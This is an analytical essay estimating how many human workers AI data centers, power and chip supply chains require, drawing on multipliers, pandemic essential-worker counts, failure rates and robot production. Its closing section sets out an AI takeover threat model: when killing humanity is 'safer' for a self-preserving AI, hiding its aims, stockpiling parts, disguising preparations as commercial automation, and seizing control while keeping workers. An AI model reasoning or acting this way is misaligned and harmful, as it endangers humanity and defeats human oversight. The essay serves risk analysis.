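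The ratio of digital to human workers is extremely uncertain, mostly because the number of digital workers is hard to estimate. The 90% interval for that number runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, or about 50 to 39,000 for each human worker. Epoch AI's token-based method gives 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers, while its method based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, gives 80 million. An older approach, which divides the fleet's computing power by a guess at the brain's, gives only about 100,000, or 13 for each human worker.

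At minimum scale, the number of people rises from 7,700 to about 71,000, and the central ratio falls from 900 to about 100. The digital workers can't take over from the humans in this comparison, because Epoch AI counts only how many could work on tasks that AI can already do, which don't include changing a pump or splicing a cable.

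## Why do other estimates come to millions or tens of millions?

The 4,900 workers counted for a 1 GW campus buy almost everything they use from people outside the count. A pump at the power plant needs a new seal, the seal factory needs rubber and electricity, and all these workers need food. Adding the suppliers doubles or triples the number. Estimates reach tens of millions only by adding the workers' households at close to present living standards, or by assuming that whole industries must stay open at close to their present size.

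### Counting suppliers, and their suppliers

Tracing the chain one supplier at a time never reaches an end, because industries buy from each other. For example, power plants need steel, and steelworks need electricity. Economists instead use input–output analysis, which represents all the purchases as a set of equations and solves them together. The Brazilian estimate of 126 construction jobs per megawatt came from an input–output model.

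Let l be the list of workers each industry employs directly per unit of output. Let A be a table with one column per industry, showing what that industry buys from each industry, itself included, to make one unit. The total labor behind one unit of each product, v, then solves:

v = l + Aᵀv

The small T means the table's rows and columns are swapped, so each row holds one industry's purchases. In words, the labor behind a product is the labor in its own industry plus the labor behind everything that industry buys.

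Take an invented economy with two industries. A unit of electricity takes 2 workers, 0.1 units of electricity and 0.3 units of goods. A unit of goods takes 8 workers, 0.1 units of electricity and 0.4 units of goods. If e and g are the total labor behind a unit of each:

e = 2 + 0.1e + 0.3g

g = 8 + 0.1e + 0.4g

The solution is e = 7.1 and g = 14.5, so a unit of electricity depends on about seven workers, only two of whom work in the electricity industry.

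The other five workers are spread across successive rounds of suppliers. The industry's immediate suppliers account for 2.6 workers, their suppliers for 1.3, and the next round for 0.6. Counting only the direct workers therefore captures 28% of the total. Adding the first round of suppliers raises that to 65%, and adding the second raises it to 83%. Life-cycle analysts, who trace the energy or pollution behind a product, have the same problem and call the missing part truncation error.

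Workers also consume goods. Suppose each uses 0.03 units. The two workers directly employed per unit of electricity then use 0.06 units, which raises the goods needed for that electricity from 0.30 to 0.36. The eight workers directly employed per unit of goods use 0.24 units, which raises the goods needed to make that unit from 0.40 to 0.64. Solving the equations again gives 12.5 workers per unit of electricity.

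A shorter calculation gives the same answer. Supplying one worker's consumption takes 0.03 × 14.5 = 0.435 workers. Those workers consume too, as do the people who supply them, so the total is 7.06 ÷ (1 − 0.435) = 12.5. This total depends heavily on living standards. If each worker uses 0.05 units of goods instead of 0.03, it rises to 25.7. At about 0.069, the workers consume everything the economy makes, so no number of them can produce electricity for anyone else.

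### What published multipliers add

The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* does this calculation for 179 American industries, using government data from before 2019. It separates supplier jobs from "induced" jobs, which depend on the wages workers spend or the taxes they pay.

| Industry | Supplier jobs per 100 direct jobs | Induced jobs per 100 direct jobs | Direct jobs as a share of direct plus supplier |
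|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation and grid | 399 | 165 | 20% |
| Oil and gas extraction | 376 | 161 | 21% |
| Data processing and hosting | 337 | 233 | 23% |
| Semiconductors and other components | 93 | 99 | 52% |
| Construction | 88 | 90 | 53% |
| Computers and peripherals | 56 | 103 | 64% |

By this measure, counting only an industry's own workers leaves out four-fifths of the labor behind the electricity and about half of the labor behind the chips.

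The brief also has a summary table for broad groups of industries, but its induced figures don't fit the detailed ones, which are safer to use. The summary table gives utilities 442 induced jobs per 100, more than the detailed table gives any of the three industries in that group. Construction is a group with only one industry, yet it has 138 in the summary table and 90 in the detailed table.

These multipliers overlap with the earlier count. The official data leave out the labor that replaces worn-out plant and machinery, so the Economic Policy Institute estimates that labor and adds it to the supplier jobs. A "supplier job" in electricity may therefore be that of a gas driller or transformer maker already included in the 4,900.

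Applying the supplier multipliers to every line of the 1 GW count adds about 10,500 people, for a total of 15,400. That is too high because it counts the drillers and transformer makers twice. Applying the multipliers only to fuel, chips and servers, heavy equipment and construction, whose own suppliers are not yet counted, avoids this. It adds 3,800 people, for a total of 8,700, but leaves out the people who provide the software, insurance and legal advice that data centers and utilities buy. The midpoint of the two totals is about 12,000, or 2.4 times the direct count. At that rate, the world's 30 GW fleet takes 360,000 people.

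Suppliers alone don't bring the total to a million. Applying every supplier and induced-job figure to every line, even with double counting, gives about 22,000 people per gigawatt, or 660,000 for the world fleet.

The multipliers could be too low for this purpose. They reflect American productivity, and the same parts and materials probably take more labor in many of the countries that supply chip factories. The data processing industry also includes a lot of office work, so it may buy less per employee than an AI campus does.

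### How a standard model reaches a million

Economists often start from spending instead of headcounts, which gives a much larger answer for AI. The same brief lists 5.7 direct and supplier jobs for every $1 million of demand for semiconductor manufacturing. At Colossus's cost of $23 million per megawatt, replacing a gigawatt of computing hardware every five years costs $4.6 billion a year, so the hardware accounts for about 26,000 people.

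The rest of the campus costs $10–23 million per megawatt, which is about $0.8 billion a year per gigawatt when spread over twenty years. At the number of workers per dollar used for construction, that adds 8,500 people. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $0.7 billion a year and adds 3,700. With the campus's own staff, the total is about 39,000 people per gigawatt, or 1.2 million for the world fleet.

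| What is counted | 1 GW campus | World's AI fleet, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating and replacement workforces | 4,900 | 147,000 |
| The same, with suppliers | 8,700–15,400 | 260,000–460,000 |
| Direct and supplier jobs, estimated from spending | 39,000 | 1,200,000 |

Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from the price of AI chips. The multiplier assumes that a semiconductor worker produces about $340,000 of output a year, but TSMC earns nearly $1.5 million per employee, and the price of an accelerator also includes Nvidia's profit. These high prices make the model overestimate the number of workers involved. Inflation since the data were collected also raises the estimate. The physical count is better evidence here, though an ordinary input–output model applied to AI spending would give a million jobs even with correct arithmetic.

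### Feeding and housing the workers

Induced-job figures are a poor measure of the supporting workforce. Like the regional job studies described earlier, they combine the people who grow the technicians' food with the staff of restaurants that open because technicians have money to spend.

A useful test for whether to count a job is whether technicians could keep coming to work if nobody did it. Without farmers, water engineers or truck drivers, they would have to stop within days. Losing nurses or the people who repair houses would take months or years to have that effect, and losing teachers would take a generation, until today's technicians retire.

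The shortcut from the two-industry example gives a rough estimate of the total. Let s be the number of workers, suppliers included, who provide for one worker and that worker's dependents. The total is then the 12,000 workers per gigawatt divided by (1 − s).

| Workers supporting one worker's household (s) | 1 GW campus | World's AI fleet, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 360,000 |
| 0.3 | 17,000 | 510,000 |
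| 0.5 | 24,000 | 720,000 |
| 0.7 | 40,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 0.9 | 120,000 | 3,600,000 |
| 0.98 | 600,000 | 18,000,000 |

A value of 0.3 might cover food, water, housing, basic health care and schooling in a rich country, though this is a guess. Household spending makes up about two-thirds of the American economy, so a value near 0.7 would cover everything American households now buy. Adding government services and the upkeep of roads and homes would raise it to 0.9 or higher.

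The estimates at the bottom of the table, where workers and their dependents consume nearly everything they produce, are in the tens of millions of people. This is one possible explanation for Cotra's similar guess. But a figure this large reflects the economy in which the machines operate. Small changes in living standards change it by millions, while the number of chips has little effect by comparison.

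All these figures are for workers. In most rich countries about half the population has a job, so the total population of such an economy would be roughly double.

### People where the task is

The calculations so far treat labor as divisible, so that a mine can contribute 2% of a miner. Cotra and Lee disagreed about this in their Asterisk conversation. Cotra asked whether a largely automated AI civilization could get by with a few thousand people. Lee didn't think so, because the jobs that still need human hands are scattered. People cut timber, climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under floors to connect fiber. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there when a machine gets stuck, and that person can't also be connecting fiber in Texas.

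Lee imagined robots doing 99% of many jobs. That wouldn't shrink a workforce a hundredfold if the remaining 1% could come up at any hour, because someone would always have to be on site. At a site with 100 workers, the remaining 1% is one person's job, but keeping one person there around the clock takes 4.47 employees. A site with 10 workers would need the same 4.47, so automation would cut only about half its staff.

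The total depends on the number of sites. Globaïa's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), an interactive map of the physical supply chain behind AI, covers 13 countries and more than 60 companies, from quartz mines and sugarcane farms to data centers. If each of 60 companies had ten indispensable sites, and each site had ten posts to fill at all hours, they would need about 27,000 people, or about 45 per site. At that rate, it would take more than 220,000 sites to reach ten million people.

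A modern economy certainly has that many workplaces. It is much harder to believe that the AI supply chain does, if we count only the companies on such a map. But the map marks only critical stages, and a mine on it buys tires, explosives and drill bits from firms that aren't on it. Many scattered jobs can also wait. If a cable can stay broken for a week, one crew can cover a large area, whereas a furnace needs someone close by.

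### Stross's hundred million

The best-known estimate of the minimum population of an industrial society comes from *Insufficient Data*, a 2010 blog post by the science fiction writer Charles Stross. He wanted to know whether a space colony could ever manage on its own, so he asked how many people it would take to maintain the technological civilization of the day, and put the lower bound at 100 million.

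In the extracts reprinted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he reasons from the need for specialists. Civil aviation alone might need half a million people. A specialist niche might need only 500, but maintaining it means training 20 newcomers a year, plus future trainers. Familiar products have also become much harder to make and repair. The crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain it with the tools and skills they had on board, which nobody can do with an airliner.

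The upper bound was about a billion people, roughly everyone in North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. That figure counts the people who took part in the industrial economy in 2010, so it doesn't measure how many of them the economy needed.

Training doesn't explain the lower bound of 100 million. If newcomers train for four years and each instructor has ten students, a specialty of 500 workers needs 80 trainees and 8 instructors, which adds 18%. A population of 100 million has about 50 million workers, enough to fill roughly 85,000 specialties of this size, or a hundred sectors as large as Stross's estimate for aviation. The estimate therefore depends on how many separate specialties a civilization has, and nobody had counted them.

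In Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that if the world had only a billion people, mostly from richer countries, they would be about 15% poorer. He argued that losing even very poor countries would make the rest poorer, because those countries supply commodities and buy exports. If the smaller world kept today's mix of rich and poor, it would need many more than a billion people.

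John Q (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, used the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries, as historical evidence. In the second half of the twentieth century, its members made almost everything a modern economy required apart from some raw materials, and their combined population didn't reach a billion until 1980. For the present, he started with 400 million Americans, a generous figure, and added 200 million people abroad to cover imports and the needs of the workers who make them. The resulting 600 million is another upper bound, since he was arguing only that a billion would be enough. One commenter thought that 500,000 to a million people could do it with the right automation, but gave no calculation.

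Another worry is that small populations lose skills. In *The Tasmania Effect*, Farrell (2010) responded to Stross by citing work by the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. In their account, skills decay in a small, isolated group because learners copy their teachers imperfectly and there are fewer outstanding teachers to copy. Farrell cautioned that the argument seemed to rest more on modeling than on direct evidence. It also concerns societies without textbooks, so it may not apply to engineers. But AI Impacts notes that engineers carry much of the knowledge behind advanced chips in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, which written records wouldn't fully replace.

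### Most of the economy serves someone else

Stross was asking about a whole civilization, with its airliners, cars and phones. AI computing needs a much smaller range of products. Most people in a modern economy work to serve consumers, and running data centers doesn't require hairdressers, tour guides or car dealers, unless the workers insist on having them. This is a good reason to think that 100 million is too high for AI computing alone.

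Consumers and data centers share suppliers. A factory that makes bearings for cars may also make them for gas turbines. Like the refinery in the earlier example, it would still need a crew if its other customers were gone. Multipliers don't capture this because they count only the turbine maker's share of the bearing workers.

Minimum staffing adds up quickly across ASML's more than 5,000 suppliers. If each employed 200 people (an illustrative figure) and none could operate with fewer, they would add a million workers to the chain behind a single kind of machine. If a tenth of each supplier's staff could make the parts ASML buys, they would add 100,000. Many suppliers probably sell things that other firms could easily provide, such as office supplies or catering, and wouldn't count at all. Counting workers in proportion to ASML's purchases, using the multiplier for semiconductors, would give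 a still smaller number.

Multipliers can also be too high. They are based on what firms buy in ordinary times, including advertising, consultants and new office furniture. A utility with no competitors and no spare cash could do without much of this for years. The figure of 399 supplier jobs per 100 electricity workers reflects average purchases at present output. If output fell by half, the number of jobs the industry needed might fall by more than half at some suppliers and hardly at all at others.

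Millions is a defensible estimate of the fewest people needed to keep AI computing running over a period long enough for machines to wear out. It depends on an assumption about how far thousands of ordinary factories could shrink, and there is little evidence about that. An estimate in the tens of millions also requires assuming that most of those factories couldn't shrink much, or that their workers would keep living as they do now.

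### The workers governments called essential

Pandemic planners have tried to count the people a country can't do without, and they didn't use input–output tables. In January 2007, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (2007), a panel of executives and public officials, told the US health secretary that more than 12 million workers, roughly one in twelve in the country, belonged in "Tier 1," the most critical group. The panel counted nearly 17 million critical workers in all three tiers.

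The government wanted to know who should get vaccines and antiviral drugs first. For *The Prioritization of Critical Infrastructure for a Pandemic Outbreak* (2007), the National Infrastructure Advisory Council surveyed companies across sectors including electricity, water, food, banking and health care, and each sector identified its own critical staff. Each industry had a reason to name more people, because it stood to get more medicine. Some sectors also took their definition of "critical" from existing business plans or government rules. The council wanted further work on the categories.

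The survey's answers about dependence may be more useful than its totals. Most sectors, including the electricity producers, put electricity among their top needs, followed by telecommunications, fuel, transportation and water. The employers, who were thinking about an emergency, also listed food and health care for workers and their families, which the supporting workforce provides.

The counts made for COVID-19 are much higher. On March 19, 2020, as an essay from SSRC, the Social Science Research Council, recounts, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on which workers were essential. Analysts then tried to turn the guidance into numbers:

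| Count | Workers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| National Infrastructure Advisory Council, Tier 1 | over 12 million | Staff named by each sector |
| National Infrastructure Advisory Council, Tiers 1–3 | nearly 17 million | Staff named by each sector |
| Brookings | 49–62 million | Federal definition, by industry |
| LMI Institute | over 104 million | Federal definition, by occupation |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 107.5 million | Health agency's list of industries, private sector only |

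Counting by occupation includes every electrician, even those who wire shops. Brookings' *How to protect essential workers during COVID-19* and LMI Institute's *Many U.S. Workers in Critical Occupations in the Fight Against COVID-19 (Revised)* both used federal definitions, but LMI's total, 71% of the American workforce, is about twice Brookings'. The highest count, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *107.5 million private sector workers in pandemic-essential industries in 2019* (2021), is based on a list from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

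None of the COVID figures is an estimate of a minimum crew. CISA's *Identifying critical infrastructure during COVID-19* describes the agency's guidance as covering workers who may need special precautions to do their jobs safely. Such a list should be broad, because leaving someone out could close a workplace.

Planners for deadlier diseases have to be stricter about whom they count as essential. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) considers outbreaks in which stockpiles and factories probably couldn't provide enough protective equipment for vital sectors. Giving equipment to people who aren't needed would then put essential workers at risk. A headcount made under that constraint would be closer to a true minimum than any from 2020.

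The 2007 figure of 12 million is the most useful one available, and it gives a rough test of the guess of tens of millions. It was about 4% of the American population at the time. Suppose AI computing depends on the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany all continuing to function at an emergency level. Together they have about 640 million people, and 4% of that is about 26 million.

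This may be the strongest argument for an answer in the tens of millions, but the figure of 26 million could be too low or too high. The planners were preparing for a temporary emergency, in which a country could live off its stocks and postpone construction, so a permanent workforce would have to be larger. On the other hand, most of the 26 million would be treating patients, policing streets and supplying food for 640 million people, the great majority of whom do nothing that keeps a data center running.

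## How far could the number be cut, and for how long?

The totals so far are for a fleet that stays the same size for decades. An operator who needed a 1 GW campus for only a few years could do without the replacement workforce, which would cut the proportional count from 4,900 people to about 2,050. To go lower, the operator would have to run the site with smaller crews or give some of the jobs to AI and robots.

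### A fleet with no new chips

If a fraction f of the chips fails permanently each year and nobody makes new ones, the share left after t years is (1 − f)ᵗ. With f at 9%, a commonly quoted rate, 62% of the chips remain after five years and half are gone after about seven.

But 9% is probably too high for permanent failures. Shilov extrapolated it from 54 days of a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s, in which faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions. David Bader, a professor of data science, gives the same figure in *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025), and roughly 5% for ordinary processors. An interruption doesn't mean a chip has died, and one bad machine can cause several. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 78% of them due to hardware. If each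 server holds eight GPUs, that is about 8 hardware interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs, close to Shilov's rate. Yet in one category of faults, engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven machines.

The Titan supercomputer has a much longer record. According to *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting GPU failures, 4,220 of its 19,319 GPUs had at least one serious failure. Over the nearly seven years of data, that is about 3.5% a year. The true failure rate may be higher, because some GPUs probably joined the machine late. But not every failure was permanent. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links both main types of failure to bad resistors on the circuit board and reports that they often led to the GPU being replaced. Goedecke also mentions an online comment about an academic cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs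 in six years, or under 4% a year.

The earlier central estimate of 4% a year therefore still looks best. At that rate, 82% of the chips remain after five years and half remain after 17. The projection is a guess beyond the first ten years, because old parts may fail faster.

One small experiment suggests that chips can still be useful after data centers retire them. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2018, and ran it for a year. They stress-tested the GPUs beforehand, removed unsuitable ones and kept 10% extra to cover failures. The cluster could run a language model with 70 billion parameters, but it used far more electricity per token than new hardware would. Retired chips could therefore extend the life of a fleet, but an operator relying on them would need more power plants for the same output.

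Losses depend heavily on whether anyone is there to move parts between servers. Suppose each server has eight GPUs and one dead GPU disables the whole machine. If 4% of GPUs fail in the first year and nobody swaps parts, 28% of the servers are lost. The table compares this with the 2–5% monthly hardware failure rate that IBM saw, assuming no repairs.

| Assumption | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
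|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of chips fail a year | 96% | 82% | 66% | 17 years |
| 9% of chips fail a year | 91% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 4% fail a year, each disabling a server of eight | 72% | 20% | 4% | 2 years |
| 2% of hardware fails a month, no repairs | 78% | 30% | 9% | 3 years |
| 5% of hardware fails a month, no repairs | 54% | 5% | under 1% | 1 year |

The last three rows are pessimistic, because software can often work around a failed chip and some faults clear after a reboot. But these rows still show why a fleet without technicians would probably shrink much faster than one without chip factories.

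Power or cooling would probably fail before either. A pump or transformer can serve thousands of chips, and liquid-cooled chips have to shut down within minutes if the coolant stops flowing. A gas-powered campus loses power when its gas supply stops, and a reactor can't run much beyond its usual refueling date. Solar panels can last thirty years, but the batteries and the electronics that connect them usually don't. An operator could shut down half the campus and use it for spare parts, as long as there were people to move them.

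### Running with a reduced crew

A labor dispute in New York shows how far a utility can cut its staff for a short time. In July 2012, Con Edison, which supplies the city's electricity, locked out about 8,500 unionized workers for nearly four weeks. About 5,000 managers kept the system running, many on long shifts. The company stopped reading meters, closed its customer offices and suspended major construction projects.

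Those managers were about 37% of the normal workforce. If the workforce that runs a 1 GW campus and its power supply could be cut to the same proportion, it would fall from 2,050 to about 760. That is optimistic for a data center or a gas field, which have fewer customer-service jobs to suspend. Four weeks is also too short for most postponed maintenance to cause failures.

Neglected maintenance can take decades to cause a failure. In November 2018, a worn hook that was nearly a century old broke on a transmission tower in California, and the live line it held came loose. The line's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had missed the wear in its inspections. The break put the line out of service and started a fire that killed 85 people. The company, which also faced claims from earlier fires, filed for bankruptcy within three months.

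An emergency crew is therefore a plausible minimum for weeks, perhaps months. After that, the number of people needed rises back toward 2,050, partly because they have to catch up on the work the emergency crew skipped.

### Desk work and hands-on work

AI could in principle take over jobs that people do entirely at a computer. Roughly half the jobs at American electric utilities are in management, engineering, finance, computing and office support, according to federal occupational statistics. The rest are mostly line workers, mechanics and plant operators.

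The statistics are less useful for data centers, because the industry category that contains them also includes many software and office jobs. JLARC's description of a typical crew is a better guide. About half the crew are contractors such as electricians, pipefitters and guards, and many of the others handle equipment, so the table uses an assumed desk-work share of only 20%. The shares for network links, fuel and manufacturing are also assumptions. The construction estimate covers only work on the building site, so all of it counts as hands-on.

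| Part of the chain, 1 GW campus | Workers | Desk share | Desk jobs | Hands-on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center crew | 700 | 20% | 140 | 560 |
| Network links | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Power plants and grid | 1,050 | 50% | 525 | 525 |
| Fuel | 250 | 30% | 75 | 175 |
| Chips, servers and heavy equipment | 2,400 | 35% | 840 | 1,560 |
| Construction | 450 | 0% | 0 | 450 |
| Total | 4,900 | 33% | 1,605 | 3,295 |

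Even if AI did all the desk work, two-thirds of the people would still be needed. The operating workforce alone would fall from 2,050 to 1,285. If half the jobs in every part of the chain were desk jobs, a share that seems too high, 2,450 of the 4,900 people would remain.

Some desk jobs at utilities, such as billing households, could disappear without AI taking them over, because a campus doesn't need them. Others are only partly desk work. A control room operator can open many switches remotely, but when one sticks, somebody has to drive out to it.

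### Unskilled people with earpieces

If AI can't do the hands-on jobs, it might supply the skill for them. In their Asterisk interview, Cotra and Lee considered an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces, with AI telling them what to do. Lee thought this kind of arrangement might become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand, mainly because the jobs are so scattered.

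They may have been answering different questions. Lee was talking about a whole society that AI runs. A thousand people is a reasonable number for running one campus, if they can be trained on the job. With AI doing the desk work, a 1 GW campus with its own gas turbines needs about 1,020 people: 560 in the data center, 25 on the network links, 120 at the power plant and on the local lines, and 315 supplying the gas. The campus could run until it ran out of spare parts. Replacing its chips would take tens of thousands more people, because the chip industry can't shrink to match one customer's demand.

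Directing people by earpiece does little to reduce the number who must be present, but it reduces the number of specialties needed. A site that keeps an electrician, a pipefitter and a server technician on duty at all hours needs about 13 people. If two generalists following instructions replaced the three specialists on duty, the site would need nine. Novices would work more slowly, at least at first, so the saving could disappear at a busy site. Some manual skills, like splicing high-voltage cable, take practice even with perfect instructions.

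The AI would also have to know what to tell the people doing the work. Lee thought that if every semiconductor worker disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong otherwise, and much of this isn't written down. Cotra replied that either companies will have trained AI on this kind of work, because automating it is profitable, or AI will be good enough at learning to start badly and improve by trial and error. The second possibility depends on having enough working machines left to practice on.

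### Robots in 2026

Inspection robots are now common. Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that manufacturers made 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025 to meet demand for inspection, security and surveillance. The cheapest cost about $1,600. Some data centers already use these robots for patrols and temperature readings. The robots could replace some of the guards' rounds, but a person would still have to fix any leaking pipe they found.

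Humanoid robots could in principle do more of the repairs, but few of those made in 2025 could do much useful work. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 that year and that production was doubling every six months. They warn against extrapolating from such a small base, especially since most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

If robots could do the hands-on work, the number needed would be less of a problem than it seems. The world's 30 GW fleet at the end of 2025 accounts for about 99,000 hands-on jobs, including replacement. A robot that worked as fast as a person for 120 hours a week would do three people's work, so 33,000 robots would be enough. That is about two years' production at the 2025 rate. A million jobs would take 330,000 robots, fewer than the roughly 500,000 humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière think could be built with the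 world's entire supply of precision gears.

If tens of millions of jobs have to be done, robot production matters much more. Thirty million jobs would take ten million robots. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots became extremely useful at the end of 2027 and demand surged. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million if the supply of gears expands quickly. Making ten million a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, unless robots did that work. Robots with more dexterous hands would be harder to mass-produce. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and similar designs could triple the number of gears per robot.

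Cotra and Lee disagree about whether current robots are limited mainly by their software or their bodies. Cotra thinks software is the bigger limit, in which case better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks that hands, batteries and durability are also far from good enough, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week isn't economically viable. Such a robot might still save labor. If it worked for 120 hours between breakdowns and each repair took a technician 20 hours, it would replace six hours of labor for every hour of repair. But it would replace unskilled labor with skilled labor, and the repairs would need parts.

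Lee also expects companies to prefer specialized machines to humanoids. The specialized machines would leave a small part of each job to a person, so somebody would still have to be on site.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's milestones for automation, set out in a post on Planned Obsolescence, measure how much output a sector would lose without its people, rather than its headcount. At adequacy, the machines can produce at least something without people. At parity, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left.

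People can still be important in a sector that has reached parity. People and machines depend on each other, so removing the people might cut output by 90% and removing the machines by 95%. The sector could still employ as many people as it does now.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI production, by which she means the entire chain from chip factories and their equipment to power plants. At adequacy, machines could produce at least something without people, even if normal output still took hundreds of thousands of workers. But the machines would also have to replace what wears out. If they make c chips a year without people and a fraction f of the fleet fails each year, the fleet settles at c ÷ f chips. If they could make 1% of the 2025 output, or 120,000 H100-equivalents a year, and 4% of the fleet failed each year, the fleet would settle at 3 million, about 15% of its size at the end of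 2025. This assumes that they could also maintain the power supply and the factories at that level.

Cotra expects AI research to reach these milestones first. She thinks adequacy there is very close, parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI would learn physical skills from much less data, so automating production would then mainly require building and deploying enough robots. Lee doubts this last step because of his experience with delivery robots and self-driving cars. Six years after he saw sidewalk robots that seemed to work well, they were still far from widespread.

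It may be hard to tell when production reaches adequacy, because no company would send its workers home to find out whether the machines could keep going, even poorly, without them. In an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects a period in which robots do much of the work, people still do odd tasks throughout the chain, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are.

### Could one powered site rebuild the rest?

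People who study AI risk have long argued online about what would happen below that level. They disagree about whether, if every person were gone, a small number of AI systems and robots could rebuild an industry before the equipment they inherited failed.

Those who think so imagine a setup as small as one chip running an AI as capable as a brilliant human, a solar panel to power it, and two remotely controlled robots. The AI would salvage more chips and panels from nearby buildings, and the robots would repair each other and build more robots from scrap. The world already contains hundreds of millions of usable chips, so there would be no hurry to make new ones. A later chip industry could be much simpler than today's, which companies have designed to keep costs low. For example, it could draw circuits with electron beams, which is far too slow to be economical now but uses machines that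 are much easier to build than ASML's.

The skeptics think industrial logistics would break down before the chips wore out, leaving the AI without power. Grids would fail within days, and most generators would stop within weeks or months without fuel, parts and repairs. Robots need the same supply chains.

This disagreement was partly about the scenario. One skeptic had assumed that the AI needed the grid, and agreed that it could rebuild, slowly and painfully, if it had its own solar panels. The more important question is how much computing power such an AI would need. At Abilene's ratio, one accelerator accounts for 3 kilowatts. At the average output of American solar panels, supplying that would take about 15 kilowatts of panels plus batteries, roughly what fits on the roofs of two or three houses. An AI that needed 10 megawatts would require more than 50 megawatts of panels, a large solar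 farm with a lot of equipment to maintain.

Optimists and skeptics also disagree about robots. A few robots that can fix each other's motors, wire up a panel and take apart a server might be able to start the process. But if robots can do these jobs only in a tidy laboratory with a person nearby, even ten thousand could wear out before building a single replacement. Current robots are much closer to the second kind. Skeptics who expect better robots within a few years therefore disagree with the optimists mostly about timing.

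The remaining disagreement is about how simple a chip industry can be. A 4% annual failure rate would leave half the chips working after 17 years, and chips in storage might last longer, so the AI would have a decade or more to learn to make new ones. Nobody has shown that a small group of machines could do it in that time, or built the simplified factory the optimists imagine.

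## Would needing human workers protect most of humanity?

An AI that depended on human workers would have a strong reason not to kill everyone. It would have much less reason to keep most people alive, because even 100 million workers are only 1.2% of the world's population. It might also be able to take control of the world while still depending on human workers.

### The argument from dependence

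The claim that dependence keeps people safe usually goes like this:

1. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running in order to pursue them.
2. To keep running, it needs chips, power and cooling.
3. Machines can't yet maintain or replace that equipment without people.
4. If the AI killed the people who do this work, it would sooner or later stop running.
5. So it won't destroy humanity.

The first four steps are about the people who do the work, while the last is about everybody. AI Impacts claims more narrowly that an AI would risk its own survival by killing every human. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It calls the relationship between AIs and people symbiotic and concludes that AIs will find it in their own interest to coexist peacefully with us.

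AI Impacts answers four objections, including that a very capable AI could work out how to run the supply chain alone. The AI might manage this, but it wouldn't know until it had tried. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough either, since most people have such hands but lack the skills for these jobs.

The AI could practice beforehand, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice. An AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid is much easier to detect than one lying about its intentions. This answer seems weaker than the first, because companies want to automate chip factories and power plants anyway. Cotra expects them to race to do so as soon as AI is able. The AI's practice would then look like ordinary business, and people would pay for it.

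The AI might also enslave the workers, or persuade them to help, until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are spread around the world, and that this is harder to get than the support of a small, chosen group. That is a good reply if the AI has openly turned against people. But an AI that hid its aims wouldn't have to persuade most of the workers, because their employers already pay them to keep the machines running.

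The last objection is that an AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill people. It concedes that murder-suicide exists among humans and is still worth considering for AI. Needing human workers could also fail to protect people if an AI cared about surviving but overestimated its own skills, or if its goal took only a few years, in which case it might never need new chips.

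### Acting now or waiting

One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it never looks for solutions from the AI's side. An AI that wanted to outlive its workers could stockpile spare parts, and it could save fuel by cutting off every customer except the data centers. It could also act before it was able to make chips, as long as it was confident that it could make them before the old ones ran out, which could take well over a decade.

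Waiting has risks for the AI too, because people might shut it down or build a rival. Let p be its chance of surviving and rebuilding if everyone died today, and q the chance that somebody stops it while it waits for robots to replace the workers. If it cares only about whether it survives in the end, killing everyone now is the better choice when:

p > 1 − q

If the AI thinks it has a 30% chance of being stopped, killing people is the safer option only if it is more than 70% confident that it could rebuild. Today its chance of rebuilding is probably close to zero, because current robots can't do most of the repair work and the AI would lose power long before it ran out of chips. Better robots would raise that chance, even if nobody intended to make killing people safer for the AI.

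The AI's third choice is to take control and keep the workers. That would lower q, because people who have lost control can no longer easily shut it down. The AI would then have little reason to gamble on rebuilding. Needing human workers therefore makes immediate extinction less attractive to an AI, partly because it gives the AI more reason to take control.

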